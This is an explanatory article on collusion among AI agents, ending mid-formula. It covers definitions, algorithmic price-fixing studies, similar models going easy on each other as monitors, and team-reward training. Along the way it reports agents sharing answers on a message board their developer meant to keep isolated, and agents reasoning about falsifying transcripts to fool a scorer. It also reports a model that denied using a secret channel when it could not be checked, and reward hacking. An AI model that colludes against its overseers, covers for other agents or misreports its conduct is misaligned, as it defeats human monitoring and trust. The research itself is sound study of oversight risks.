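# Collusion among AI agents trained to cooperate

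## What is collusion between AI agents?

In the broadest sense, collusion between AI agents is cooperation among them that people did not want. An agent is an AI model, now usually a large language model, that uses tools such as a browser or a command line to pursue a task over many steps, whereas a chatbot just answers a question. For example, an agent asked to fix a program reads the code, changes it, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again, sometimes for days.

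Developers often run agents in groups. In a common arrangement, one agent, the orchestrator, splits a large task among subagents, which work at the same time and send back their results. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when such systems interact, gives practical reasons for dividing work this way. Some parts of a task have to happen simultaneously, a single agent handling the whole task may face a problem too complex to solve, and a group can still succeed when one member fails.

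Much of an agent's skill comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make what it did in high-scoring attempts more likely. For a programming task, the grader may be just a set of automatic tests, and a model can sometimes pass them in a way the designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. When several agents share a task, the developer can give them all a team reward, a single score for the group's result. That score alone does not show which agent found the answer and which one did nothing.

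Agents also produce far more text than people can read, so developers use some agents to check others. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the conduct of OpenAI agents over several days in July 2026. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and six days on site at the company. They had AI agents do most of the reading, often with nested trees of subagents, and spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits on it. The model that did the reading was one of the two under investigation, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

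A monitor is a person or model that watches agents and reports or stops bad behaviour. Most monitors read what agents do and write, including the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model produces before it acts. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) tests monitors that instead read the numerical activity inside each model. An AI monitor of either kind helps only if it does not side with the agents it watches. Hammond and colleagues point out that several other safety methods also assume that AI systems will not side with each other, including adversarial training, in which one model searches for inputs that make another misbehave, and schemes in which AI systems help people judge work that people cannot judge alone.

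### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of agents by whether people want the agents to cooperate. If people want cooperation and the agents share a goal, the failure is miscoordination, which means the agents cannot fit their actions together. In a small experiment in the survey, one language model was trained to follow the American rule of pulling over to the right for an ambulance, and another the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

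Conflict is the kind of failure that occurs when agents have different goals. The survey's definition includes any outcome where a change could have made one agent better off without making another worse off, so overfishing counts as well as war. In GovSim, a 2024 benchmark, groups of language-model agents managed a shared lake, pasture or pollution limit, and even the best models exhausted the resource in nearly half of the runs.

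Collusion between AI agents is cooperation where people do not want it. Markets are the standard example, because buyers rely on sellers to compete. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017, and Hammond and colleagues cite a study in which margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. This can happen without anyone instructing an algorithm to fix prices, because the algorithm may learn that high prices are profitable. Economists call collusion explicit when the parties communicate and tacit when each only reacts to the other's moves.

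According to the survey, miscoordination should become rarer as models get better at communicating and at predicting one another, but the same improvements may make collusion worse. The survey also notes that AI agents don't have to be rivals to collude. Economists usually study firms that cooperate despite having reasons to compete, but agents with identical goals can also cooperate in ways nobody wanted, and a team reward gives agents identical goals by design.

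### Four definitions

Hammond and colleagues define AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. They acknowledge that there is no universal definition and that the word usually also implies secrecy and harm to someone else. Other researchers base their definitions on those two features.

Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, wanted a definition that applies to learning agents in general. As Rose and colleagues recount, they started from the usual ingredients (a secret agreement, an intention, and mutual benefit at the expense of others) and kept only the last. Harm is harm whether or not the agents hide it, and they did not want to assume that machines have intentions. Their setting is a game in which each player sees only part of the situation and acts repeatedly. Write $\pi$ for a complete description of how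 all the players behave, and $U^i(\pi)$ for the payoff that player $i$ gets as a result. Take a group $C$ of at least two colluders and a separate, non-empty group $V$ of victims. Then a new pattern of behaviour $\pi'$ is *weakly collusive* relative to $\pi$ if

$$U^j(\pi') > U^j(\pi) \text{ for every } j \in C, \qquad U^i(\pi') < U^i(\pi) \text{ for every } i \in V.$$

It is *strongly collusive* if both patterns are also Nash equilibria, meaning that no player could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

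In an invented example, two sellers earn 1 each when they compete and 2 each when both charge a high price, which cuts the buyer's benefit from 4 to 1. Moving to the high price is weakly collusive. In a single round it is not strongly collusive, because either seller would gain by undercutting the other. If the sellers meet repeatedly and each answers a price cut with a price war, undercutting may no longer be profitable, in which case the high price is also an equilibrium.

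Retaliation of this kind is part of the definition in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026), which turns on harm to a third party. The agents follow a path of play $Q^0$ and have, for each agent $j$, a punishment path that begins if $j$ deviates. Their behaviour is collusive if the third party does worse on $Q^0$ than it would if the agents played the one-round equilibrium for ever:

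$$W(Q^0) < W(Q^{\mathrm{Nash}}), \qquad W(Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \delta^{t-1} w(q(t)).$$

Here $w$ is the third party's welfare in one round, and $\delta$ is a discount that makes later rounds count for less. The third party does not have to be a player. The definition includes tacit collusion because it does not require the agents to exchange messages.

In the dictionary sense, collusion is a secret agreement. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025), a study of agents that spread misinformation or commit fraud in online shops, gives a fuller definition. Under this definition, agents collude when they "secretly coordinate their actions" against the rules the system's designer intended, and gain at the expense of others.

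Four cases show how these definitions differ: firms form a price cartel; friends plan a surprise party; a monitor catches an agent hacking and reports it to the user; and several agents, each told to work alone, share answers without trying to hide it from people.

| Definition | Price cartel | Surprise party | Monitor reports an agent | Agents share answers openly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted cooperation (Hammond and colleagues) | Yes | No, unless the guest hates it | No | Yes |
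| Joint gain at a victim's expense (Foxabbott and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes, if monitor and user are both players | Only if another player loses |
| Secret agreement (dictionary sense) | Yes, if the firms hide it | Yes | No, if the agent knows that the monitor reports | No |
| Harm to a third party | Yes | No | Depends on whether the agent's losses count | Depends on whether a spoiled test counts as harm |

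The monitor is the most troublesome case for the payoff definition, which can class both honest reporting and covering up as weakly collusive. Compared with silence, reporting benefits the monitor and the user at the hacking agent's expense. But if the monitor does better by covering for the agent, silence benefits those two at the user's expense. Counting only AI agents as colluders exempts a single honest monitor, but not two honest monitors working together. The definition also covers two friends who improve a business plan together and take customers from their competitors, which most people would call fair competition.

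Rose and colleagues object to this definition for other reasons. It assumes that each agent has known and coherent preferences, which may not be true of a language model, and it counts only harm to the players. They note that in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, the agents' cooperation harmed an outside company but left no agent worse off. They therefore let a platform's operator label actions as harmful or acceptable. Under their definition, a group colludes when its members have communicated, even if only through intermediaries or by observing one another's past actions, and then all take the harmful action. Ideally, the definition would also require that the communication caused the action, so that the action would not have happened without a particular message. Checking this means rerunning events without the message, which is often impossible, so the working definition requires only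 a correlation between the communication and the action.

This definition gives researchers something to measure. It also excludes agents that act alike without any exchange, and the operator who writes the labels has to settle the hard part of the question.

### Does the line depend on human wishes?

An operator's label reflects what the operator wants, and so does the choice of whose welfare to include in $w$, though less openly. This is the core of an argument that collusion is just cooperation people do not like, with no deeper property separating the two.

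Price-fixing illustrates how collusion can have the same structure as cooperation that people approve of. A cartel solves a coordination problem for its members, since each firm is tempted to undercut the others, but all of them earn less if they all do. Two AI companies that agree to train their models more slowly for safety's sake are solving a similar problem. Whether to call their agreement collusion depends on what one thinks about the dangers of AI, not on how the agreement is structured. Similarly, in the monitor case, the monitor and the user are colluding from the hacking agent's point of view.

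If this is right, developers could not expect to find and remove a separate ability to collude. They train agents to coordinate on large programming tasks by dividing work, sharing findings and trusting each other's reports, and unwanted cooperation requires the same abilities. It would make more sense to assess both how well a model can coordinate with other agents and how inclined it is to do so when it should not.

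Defenders of the dictionary definition reply that secrecy already separates collusion from other cooperation, without depending on anyone's preferences. Agents writing a program together would readily tell an outsider what they are doing, but agents that want to keep their message board hidden would not. Secrecy also distinguishes the two sides of the monitor case, because a monitor that keeps quiet for the agent's sake deceives the user, while one that announces its reports deceives nobody. On this view, a developer willing to accept a somewhat less useful model could train it to make no secret agreements. The model might, for instance, refuse to test a system's security on the grounds that it would be colluding with its user against the system's owner.

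It is hard to say from whom an agreement must be secret to count as collusion. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered language models a private channel to one other player in a four-player bluffing game. They then asked models that had accepted a neutrally worded offer whether they had done so. Claude Sonnet 5 always admitted it when the questioner could check the record and always denied it otherwise. Claude Opus 5 admitted it every time. The channel was hidden from the other players throughout. If collusion requires secrecy from an overseer, then whether the same private channel counts as collusion depends on who can read the logs. When the questioner could not check, Sonnet 5 also denied, in 13 of 16 trials, having accepted a tool that was fair and open to every player, so concealment was also a poor sign of unfairness. These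 trials measured what the models reported, not how they then played.

The other difficulty is whether open cooperation counts as collusion. The OpenAI agents exchanged help on a message board although the company had meant to isolate them. Wijk and colleagues found that when the agents reasoned about falsifying their transcripts, they aimed to fool an automated scorer, not people. Agents that try to falsify records are arguably not being open, but many people called the episode collusion without first settling whether it was secret. It would also have been a serious failure of isolation even if a supervisor had received every message.

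The most dangerous cases of collusion at present are secret, because agents that coordinate against people who can shut them down have to hide it to succeed. This is a good reason to look for concealment but a weak reason to define collusion as secret, since that definition would exclude agents that cooperate openly while nobody is reading what they write.

From here on, collusion therefore means agents cooperating in a way that the people responsible for them did not want. Those people are the developers who train the agents and the organisations and users who put them to work. For agents in a market, "people responsible" has to stretch a little to include the authorities that make the market's rules, because otherwise a cartel that pleased every seller would not count. Under this definition, the cartel and the answer-sharing agents collude, while the party planners and the reporting monitor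 do not, as expected.

If collusion is defined by what people want, they can decide after the event that they never wanted what happened. *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing*, a study of models that favour their own output, defines collusion as an agent's failure to keep to its assigned role as a result of interaction with other agents. This definition could help because the role is on record before anything goes wrong. An instruction to work alone, a separate sandbox for each agent or an assignment to check another agent's work is good evidence of what people wanted at the time. A complaint first made after the results are known is much weaker evidence.

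Agents may collude because training rewarded them for working together, or they may behave alike because they are copies of one model.

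## How does coordination learned in training differ from coordination by accident?

Suppose a company asks two agents to review a change to a program without seeing each other's verdicts, and both approve it even though it contains a serious bug. The company cannot tell from the approvals alone whether the agents colluded, because at least four causes could have produced them.

The agents' coordination may be trained, meaning that they learned to back a teammate's work because the developer trained them in teams that shared a score. Developers do train models to work in teams. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a group of language-model agents that all learn from one collective reward, with no individual credit. It also reports that the makers of the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash added a bonus for collaboration to the team's reward. OpenAI intends most of its agents to stay isolated from one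 another during training, but in some samples it lets a model delegate work to other agents, which can then communicate.

Training may instead have rewarded each agent only for its own result, in a setting where coordinating happened to increase that reward. For example, if two reviewers each received more reward when their verdicts matched, they could easily match by approving everything.

The agents may also have picked up the habit after training, through in-context learning. For instance, they may have read in a project log that earlier reviewers approved everything and nobody objected. *PROVE* (2026) is an attempt to reduce collusion that develops over long interactions.

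The two agents may also be copies of one model with the same blind spot. Neither would have found the bug alone, and their agreement is purely accidental because it required no reward, message or shared history. Making the same mistake is hardly cooperation, so it arguably is not collusion, but the company ends up with the same bug as if they had colluded.

The company's next step should depend on the cause. A reviewer from another developer would probably help if the agents shared a blind spot. It might not help if the first reviewer had learned to back any teammate, regardless of who developed that teammate.

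### Collusion for individual profit

Economists have long studied how firms that pursue only their own profit can end up coordinating. Suppose two sellers of similar products set their prices at the same time over many rounds. A seller makes a profit of $C$ per round when both keep their prices high (collude), $N$ when both compete, and $D$ when it defects by undercutting a rival that keeps its price high. If $D = 15$, $C = 10$ and $N = 5$, a seller that will never meet its rival again gains 5 by undercutting.

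Now let them meet repeatedly. Each seller charges the high price until the other undercuts it, and from then on competes for ever. Profit in the next round counts for $\delta$ times as much as profit now. This discount factor lies between 0 and 1, and it is low for a seller that is impatient or expects the market to close soon. Colluding for ever is then worth $C/(1-\delta)$, while undercutting brings $D$ once and $N$ in every later round. Collusion holds if

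$$\frac{C}{1-\delta} \ge D + \frac{\delta N}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{which simplifies to} \qquad \delta \ge \frac{D-C}{D-N}.$$

In the example, the threshold is $5/10 = 0.5$. For a patient seller with $\delta = 0.9$, colluding is worth 100 and undercutting is worth 60. For an impatient seller with $\delta = 0.3$, colluding is worth about 14 and undercutting is worth about 17.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this condition for two sellers and extends it to sellers that notice a rival's price cut only with probability $\rho$. The threshold becomes $(D-C)/(D-C+\rho(C-N))$. If the sellers in the example notice half of all cuts, the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.67.

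The condition shows only that collusion can last once it exists. Competing in every round is also an equilibrium, and the formula doesn't explain how sellers who never talk would arrive at the high price.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, ran simulations to see whether simple learning algorithms would get there by trial and error. Their sellers used Q-learning, an old form of reinforcement learning that keeps its estimates in a table. With 15 possible prices and a memory of one round, a pair of sellers can be in $15 \times 15 = 225$ situations, and each seller keeps 15 estimates for each situation, one per price it could charge next. After every round it updates a single entry:

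$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

Here $s$ is the pair of prices from the previous round, $a$ the price the seller chose, $\pi$ the profit it earned, $s'$ the new pair of prices, and $\alpha$ how quickly new experience overwrites old. A seller starts by choosing prices at random and gradually shifts to whichever price has the highest estimate. Each seller is rewarded only for its own profit, and the sellers cannot exchange messages.

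The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, with $\delta = 0.95$. The sellers typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, and their profits ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. In the setting the researchers examined most closely, profits were 85% of the way there with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

They then forced one seller to cut its price for a single round. The rival cut its price in response, and in most cases both returned to their old prices after five to seven rounds. More than 95% of the time, the cut cost the seller more than it gained. Short-sighted sellers did not collude much. At $\delta = 0.35$, just below this market's threshold of about 0.4, the 85% figure fell to 16%, and rounding to the permitted prices could account for about 12 of those 16 points. Sellers without memory, which cannot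 punish a rival's price cut, also earned little more than the competitive profit. Calvano and colleagues concluded that their algorithms had learned genuine tacit collusion.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 into the same kind of market. They ran 21 sessions of 300 rounds for each of two prompts. In every round the model received up to 100 rounds of price history, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous round. In both prompts, they instructed it to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or revealing that the competitor was a machine. One prompt added only a reminder about profit, while the other included a statement that a seller who undercuts its competitor usually sells more.

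Prices rose above the competitive level under both prompts, and when the prompt included the reminder about profit, the sellers together earned nearly as much as a monopolist would. They reached these levels within 300 rounds, without any training on prices.

Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in GPT-4's notes mentioned price wars, nearly always as something to avoid. To check whether such notes affected prices, the researchers rewound the sessions to an early round, replaced the model's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it set a price. Across 3,024 trials, prices rose by roughly a tenth of the gap between the competitive and the monopoly price. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by about as much. The effect was modest, perhaps because many of the agents were already avoiding price wars. Punishment was also mild. When a rival's price was a dollar lower, a seller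 with the profit reminder charged about 10 cents less in the next round.

The August 2026 version of the study reports that the results hold for GPT-5.2. Researchers still don't know what in a language model's training makes it avoid price wars. Fish and colleagues suggest that models may have picked up the idea from published writing on cartels, possibly including papers like their own.

Sellers can also collude by dividing a market. Ghaemi's survey, *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets*, describes simulations in which language-model sellers each specialised in certain products, avoided competing with the others for hundreds of rounds, and charged well above the competitive price.

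### Did the algorithms really collude?

Many economists reserve the word collusion for high prices sustained by the threat of punishment. On this view, sellers that fail to notice a profitable price cut are making a mistake rather than colluding. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) divides the research accordingly, into algorithms that learn collusive strategies and algorithms whose statistical errors raise prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) points to sellers that reach high prices even though they store too little information to threaten anyone. In *Learning to Charge More* (2025), Q-learning sellers stop experimenting while prices are high, so they never learn that undercutting would be profitable.

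Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested which description fits the sellers studied by Calvano and colleagues. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same market and reproduced both the high prices and the apparent punishment. Then they switched learning off and examined what each seller would do in every situation.

The apparent punishment was indiscriminate. When the researchers forced a seller to raise its price, which helps its rival, the rival usually started the same price war. In 914 pairs, prices returned to the same point from every possible starting position, so they would have recovered after any disturbance, not just a price cut. The researchers also matched each seller with a scripted rival that kept its price high until the seller undercut it, then competed forever. Within four rounds, 77% of the sellers had undercut it.

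Undercutting could still be profitable despite punishment, but the sellers had never tried the most profitable way to do it. A one-round price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, much as Calvano and colleagues had found. But a seller that planned its price cuts optimally against its own partner would have earned 17.5% more on average.

The most informative test was to swap partners. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, sellers scored 0.669 with the partner they had trained with and 0.134 with a partner from another session. Calvano and colleagues had earlier found that such a swap cut profit gains from 85% to about 20%, though further learning restored part of them. The sellers seem to have learned routines that worked only within their own pair, rather than a general strategy for colluding.

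This criticism is convincing for sellers that store their estimates in a table, but it may not apply to other sellers. In *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023), sellers that used neural networks answered a rival's price cut with lower prices and generally tolerated a price rise, which is much closer to real punishment. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) also reports little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices. And customers pay the high price whatever its cause. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes this argument but warns against treating high prices and collusion as the same thing.

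The GPT-4 agents had never trained together on prices, so a routine learned in long joint training cannot explain what they did. Language-model sellers also adjust their prices to incentives. Keppo and colleagues ran markets with a version of DeepSeek-R1, ten times for each condition, and set each seller's patience in its prompt. Two patient sellers charged 22% more than the competitive price, two sellers that valued only current profit charged the competitive price, and a mixed pair charged 10% more. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three patient sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five.

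*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the prompt comparison of Fish and colleagues with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found the same pattern, though with prices further from the monopoly level. A warning in the prompt lowered prices only partly. Subtracting expected damages for collusion from the sellers' profits brought prices close to the competitive level.

The evidence that incentives drive coordination is now better for language models than for the Q-learning sellers that this research began with. However, nobody in these experiments trained the language models to make a profit. Their incentive came from the prompt, and their strategy came from general knowledge, the price history they were shown, or both.

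### Agents that merely resemble one another

Models that learn from similar data tend to make similar mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, set out to measure this. Simply counting how often two models agree is misleading, because two good models agree on most questions just by being right. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. A standard measure subtracts this:

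$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. If the two models in fact match on 91% of questions, $k$ is $0.09/0.18 = 0.5$. The researchers refined the measure so that it also considers which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is.

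If the two reviewers each miss 10% of bugs and their mistakes are unrelated, they both miss a given bug 1% of the time. With $k = 0.5$, they both miss it 5.5% of the time, even without colluding.

Models also tend to give higher marks to models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers as right or wrong without access to the correct answers. The correlation between a judge's marks and its similarity to the model it was judging averaged 0.84. Part of this arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after accounting for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% right against 41%. Goel and colleagues also found that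 models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

A monitor can go easy on agents similar to itself without colluding with them, though the leniency may look like collusion. The experiment did not reward leniency, and a judge that shares a model's misconceptions will mark the model's wrong answers as right by mistake.

Agents can also converge because they see what others are doing. In an experiment by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, up to 1,000 agents settled on the same meaningless choice. *Science Advances* published the research in 2026, and Öz (2026) reported on it that August in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*.

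The researchers started with a group of agents, all copies of one model, and gave half of them one arbitrary opinion and half another. They then picked one agent at a time, showed it every other agent's current opinion, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, and the prompt contained no instruction to agree and no incentive for agreeing.

They tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. For nearly all of them, one formula described the chance that an agent picks the first opinion:

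$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right].$$

Here $m$ is the first opinion's lead, as a share of the group, and $\beta$ is what the researchers call the majority force. At $\beta = 0$ an agent is equally likely to choose either opinion. With $\beta = 3.5$ and a split of 600 to 400, $m$ is 0.2 and an agent joins the majority about 80% of the time, so a small lead tends to grow. A group of $N$ agents reaches full agreement quickly if $\beta$ exceeds about $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$, which is 3.5 for 1,000 agents.

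For most models the majority force weakens as the group grows, which limits the size of a group that can agree. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement at 1,000, the largest size tested. These models are now old, and the limit rose steeply with general ability, so current models may well have no practical limit in a task this simple.

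The agents were conforming rather than matching blindly, because they could see everyone else's choice. De Marzo and colleagues did have to remove one source of blind matching. When the two opinions were named "yes" and "no", the models strongly preferred "yes", so copies of such a model would agree on "yes" even without seeing each other's choices. The researchers therefore named the opinions with meaningless letters and kept swapping them at random.

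The experiment does not show that the agents had a drive to cooperate, because they did not divide any work and no agent gave up anything by joining the majority. De Marzo told Öz that the results show a basic ingredient of coordination, not that agents can work together on complex tasks. The models' earlier training may also have made them conformist. The agents were not rewarded for agreeing during the experiment, but the experiment does not rule out such a reward in earlier training.

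### Telling the causes apart

Each cause predicts something different when an experimenter changes the agents' training, their partners or their incentives.

| Test | Trained coordination | Individual gain | In-context learning | Resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the cooperative training | Weakens | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Follow it across training | Grows with team training | Grows as agents learn that it pays | Appears only after agents interact | Exists early, may grow with ability |
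| Swap the partner for a stranger | Persists if training partners varied | Persists only if the strategy is general | Weakens until a new history builds up | Persists with a copy, weakens with a different model |
| Remove the incentive | Persists at first | Disappears | May persist while the history is in view | Persists |
| Make helping costly | Agents may still help | Agents help only if it pays them back | Depends on the history | Agents do not help |

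The most direct test of whether agents learned to coordinate from cooperative training is to leave that training out. Ideally, a developer would train two copies of a model on the same tasks for the same length of time, one with team rewards and the other with individual rewards. If the second copy received less training, it might coordinate worse only because it was a weaker model.

*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) compares trained and untrained models on cooperation that people want. Three small language models trained to collaborate scored higher than their untrained versions on all seven tasks that were not included in the training. The same training with a reward for only the final team result also helped, but the models that were also rewarded for individual statements and requests scored 21 to 25 points higher in total. Training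 can evidently produce collaboration that carries over to new tasks, and the details of the reward affect how much. Finding out whether it also carries over to tasks where people want agents to work alone would require the same comparison on those tasks.

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training, so they can see when a behaviour first appeared. If two agents start covering for each other soon after team training begins, the team training is a likely cause. But the model is also becoming more capable, and more capable models conform in larger groups and make more similar mistakes. A steady rise in the behaviour across checkpoints is therefore weak evidence that team training caused it, unless a model of similar ability trained without team rewards shows no such rise.

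Swapping partners was decisive for the Q-learning sellers, but with language models the choice of new partner matters. A fresh copy of the same model removes any shared history but keeps the resemblance, while a model from another developer removes both. When Keppo and colleagues paired a language model with a Q-learning seller, prices were only 2% to 8% above the competitive level. A model with 32 billion parameters and one with 14 billion still charged 21% more than the competitive price, with the larger one leading and the smaller one following. So collusion doesn't require identical copies, though two sizes of language model are much more alike than a language model and a Q-learning seller.

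An experimenter can remove the incentive by making the agents short-sighted, as in the pricing studies, or by changing their rewards. For example, the company could reward its reviewers for each bug they find and not for matching verdicts. This is best done without further training, because a learned habit would eventually fade under a new reward and then look like a response to incentives. Calvano and colleagues ran into a related problem because changing the discount factor in Q-learning also changes how fast the algorithm learns, so their sellers differed in learning speed as well as patience.

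The last test is whether an agent will lower its own score to help another. A team reward can make this worthwhile if the group's score rises by more. An agent trained only on its own score has no reason to do it unless it expects the other to return the favour. A sacrifice in a repeated game could therefore come from either kind of training. For example, a cartel member that starts a price war loses money at first in order to protect its later profits. A clearer test uses agents that meet only once.

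Suppose the company offers each reviewer a bonus for pointing out a mistake in the other's report, and tells them truthfully that they will not work together again. A reviewer that agreed to collude for its own gain should take the bonus. One that has learned to protect teammates may stay silent. A reviewer with the same blind spot as its teammate will also stay silent, because it does not see the mistake. To distinguish these last two cases, the company would also have to check whether the reviewer can recognise the same mistake in a stranger's work.

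### When several causes act at once

In practice, learned and accidental coordination overlap. Developers often train a team from copies of one model. If the copies already tend to choose the same plan because they are alike, and the plan succeeds, the team reward strengthens that tendency. Leaving out the cooperative training would then weaken the coordination, even though the tendency existed before that training.

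The agreement among the 1,000 agents also had two causes. The agents were copies of one model, but each changed its choice because of what it had just read. If the experimenters had hidden the list of opinions, the agreement should have disappeared, so it was partly due to in-context influence. Similarly, when a language model sets high prices, it is responding to an incentive in its prompt, but it may have learned its strategy from economics textbooks, and its rival may be a copy of itself.

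All four causes could have contributed to the message-board incident at OpenAI that Wijk and colleagues investigated. OpenAI's training had included some multi-agent work. The agents could read one another's posts, and many were copies of the same model. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also lists reward hacking and persistence among its lessons for alignment, and an agent that pursues a high score for itself has reason to use any help it can find. To learn how much team training added, researchers would have to remove it and keep the other causes in place.

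## How does training teach agents to work together, and why might the habit spread?

Team training uses the same algorithms as other reinforcement learning, and only the score is different. Write $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that a model takes action $a$ in situation $s$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. After each attempt at a task, a basic policy-gradient algorithm makes this change:

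$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(R-\bar R)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

Here $R$ is the reward for the attempt, $\bar R$ is the average reward for attempts at the same task, and $\eta$ is the size of the update. The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make the action at step $t$ more likely. The update makes every action in an attempt slightly more likely if the attempt scored above average, and slightly less likely if it scored below. With a team reward, $R$ is the group's score and the sum runs over the steps of every agent.

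In a simple example, two agents are writing parts of the same program. One can stop to explain a bug to the other, which lowers its own result by 1 point and raises its partner's by 3. If the agent's reward is its own result, explaining changes the reward by $-1$, and training makes explaining rarer. If the reward is the sum of both results, explaining changes it by $+2$, and training makes explaining more common. If the reward is the agent's own result plus $a$ times its partner's, the change is $3a-1$, so training makes explaining more common when $a$ exceeds $1/3$.

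In the simplest model of such an agent, a single parameter sets the probability $p$ of explaining, and a training step of size 1 changes that parameter by $p(1-p)(3a-1)$ on average. After one such step, an agent that starts out explaining 50% of the time does so about 62% of the time under the team reward, and about 44% under its own reward.

Two agents that both explain each end up 2 points better off than two that never do. Training on individual results still removes the habit of explaining, even if the agents are copies of each other, because the help an agent receives in a single exchange does not depend on whether it gave any.

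The habit can spread because a language model uses the same parameters for everything. In the Q-learning sellers' tables, an update for one pair of prices left the entries for other pairs unchanged. But training a language model to explain a bug to a teammate also changes what it does in similar situations, including some that never came up in training.

The reward does not determine how broadly a model applies the habit of cooperating. In a typical team task, the orchestrator has chosen the partners, the developer has provided a messaging tool, and sharing is allowed. A model that learned to help only under those conditions would earn the same reward as one that learned to help any agent, through any channel, on any task. Which rule the model learns depends on its earlier training, its instructions and which rule is easier to learn. The broad rule may well be easier, since it has fewer conditions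 to check.

### Who earned the reward?

Credit assignment means tracing a result back to the actions that caused it. The simplest method, uniform credit, weights every step of every agent by the same $R-\bar R$, the reward minus its average. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 84 works, lists free-riding as one consequence, because an idle agent gets as much credit as a busy one.

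Useful contributions are also hard to detect. If a careful check by one subagent raises the team's chance of success from 80% to 82%, a trainer would need roughly 800 runs with the check and 800 without it just for the difference to equal its standard error. Longer tasks make this harder. Academic experiments in Zhang's collection mostly involve 10 to 100 steps, while one commercial system runs to 4,000.

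One more precise method, based on the Shapley value from game theory, credits an agent with the improvement it brings when it joins the team, averaged over every order in which the agents could join. Another estimates how the result would have changed if an agent had sent a different message. Zhang found only one method that explicitly does this for individual messages.

Better credit assignment would reduce free-riding, but it would not limit cooperation to the cases people want. If one agent leaks the answers to a test and the whole team passes, perfect credit assignment would give the leaker most of the credit unless the grader recognised the leak as cheating. When the grader is a language model from the same family as the agents, its judgements and theirs can converge until the score carries no information. Zhang calls this verifier collusion, though under the distinctions drawn earlier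 it may be resemblance rather than collusion.

### Private conventions

The easiest training partner for an agent is a copy of itself. Training this way is called self-play, and in cooperative games it tends to produce conventions. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) follows the philosopher David Lewis in defining a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that settles a coordination problem with several possible solutions. Driving on the left is an example.

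*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game of ten levers to show why agents trained together can fail with strangers. Two players who cannot talk each choose a lever and score only if they choose the same one. A match scores 1 point on nine of the levers and 0.9 on the tenth. Agents trained together learn to choose the same one of the nine and score 1. Agents from separate training runs have usually settled on different levers, so they score nothing when paired. A player who knows that its partner is a stranger should choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that stands out.

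The researchers' remedy was to stop partners from agreeing on arbitrary labels. Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of strategies $\pi^1, \pi^2$ with the highest expected score $J(\pi^1,\pi^2)$. Other-play instead maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\, J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big),$$

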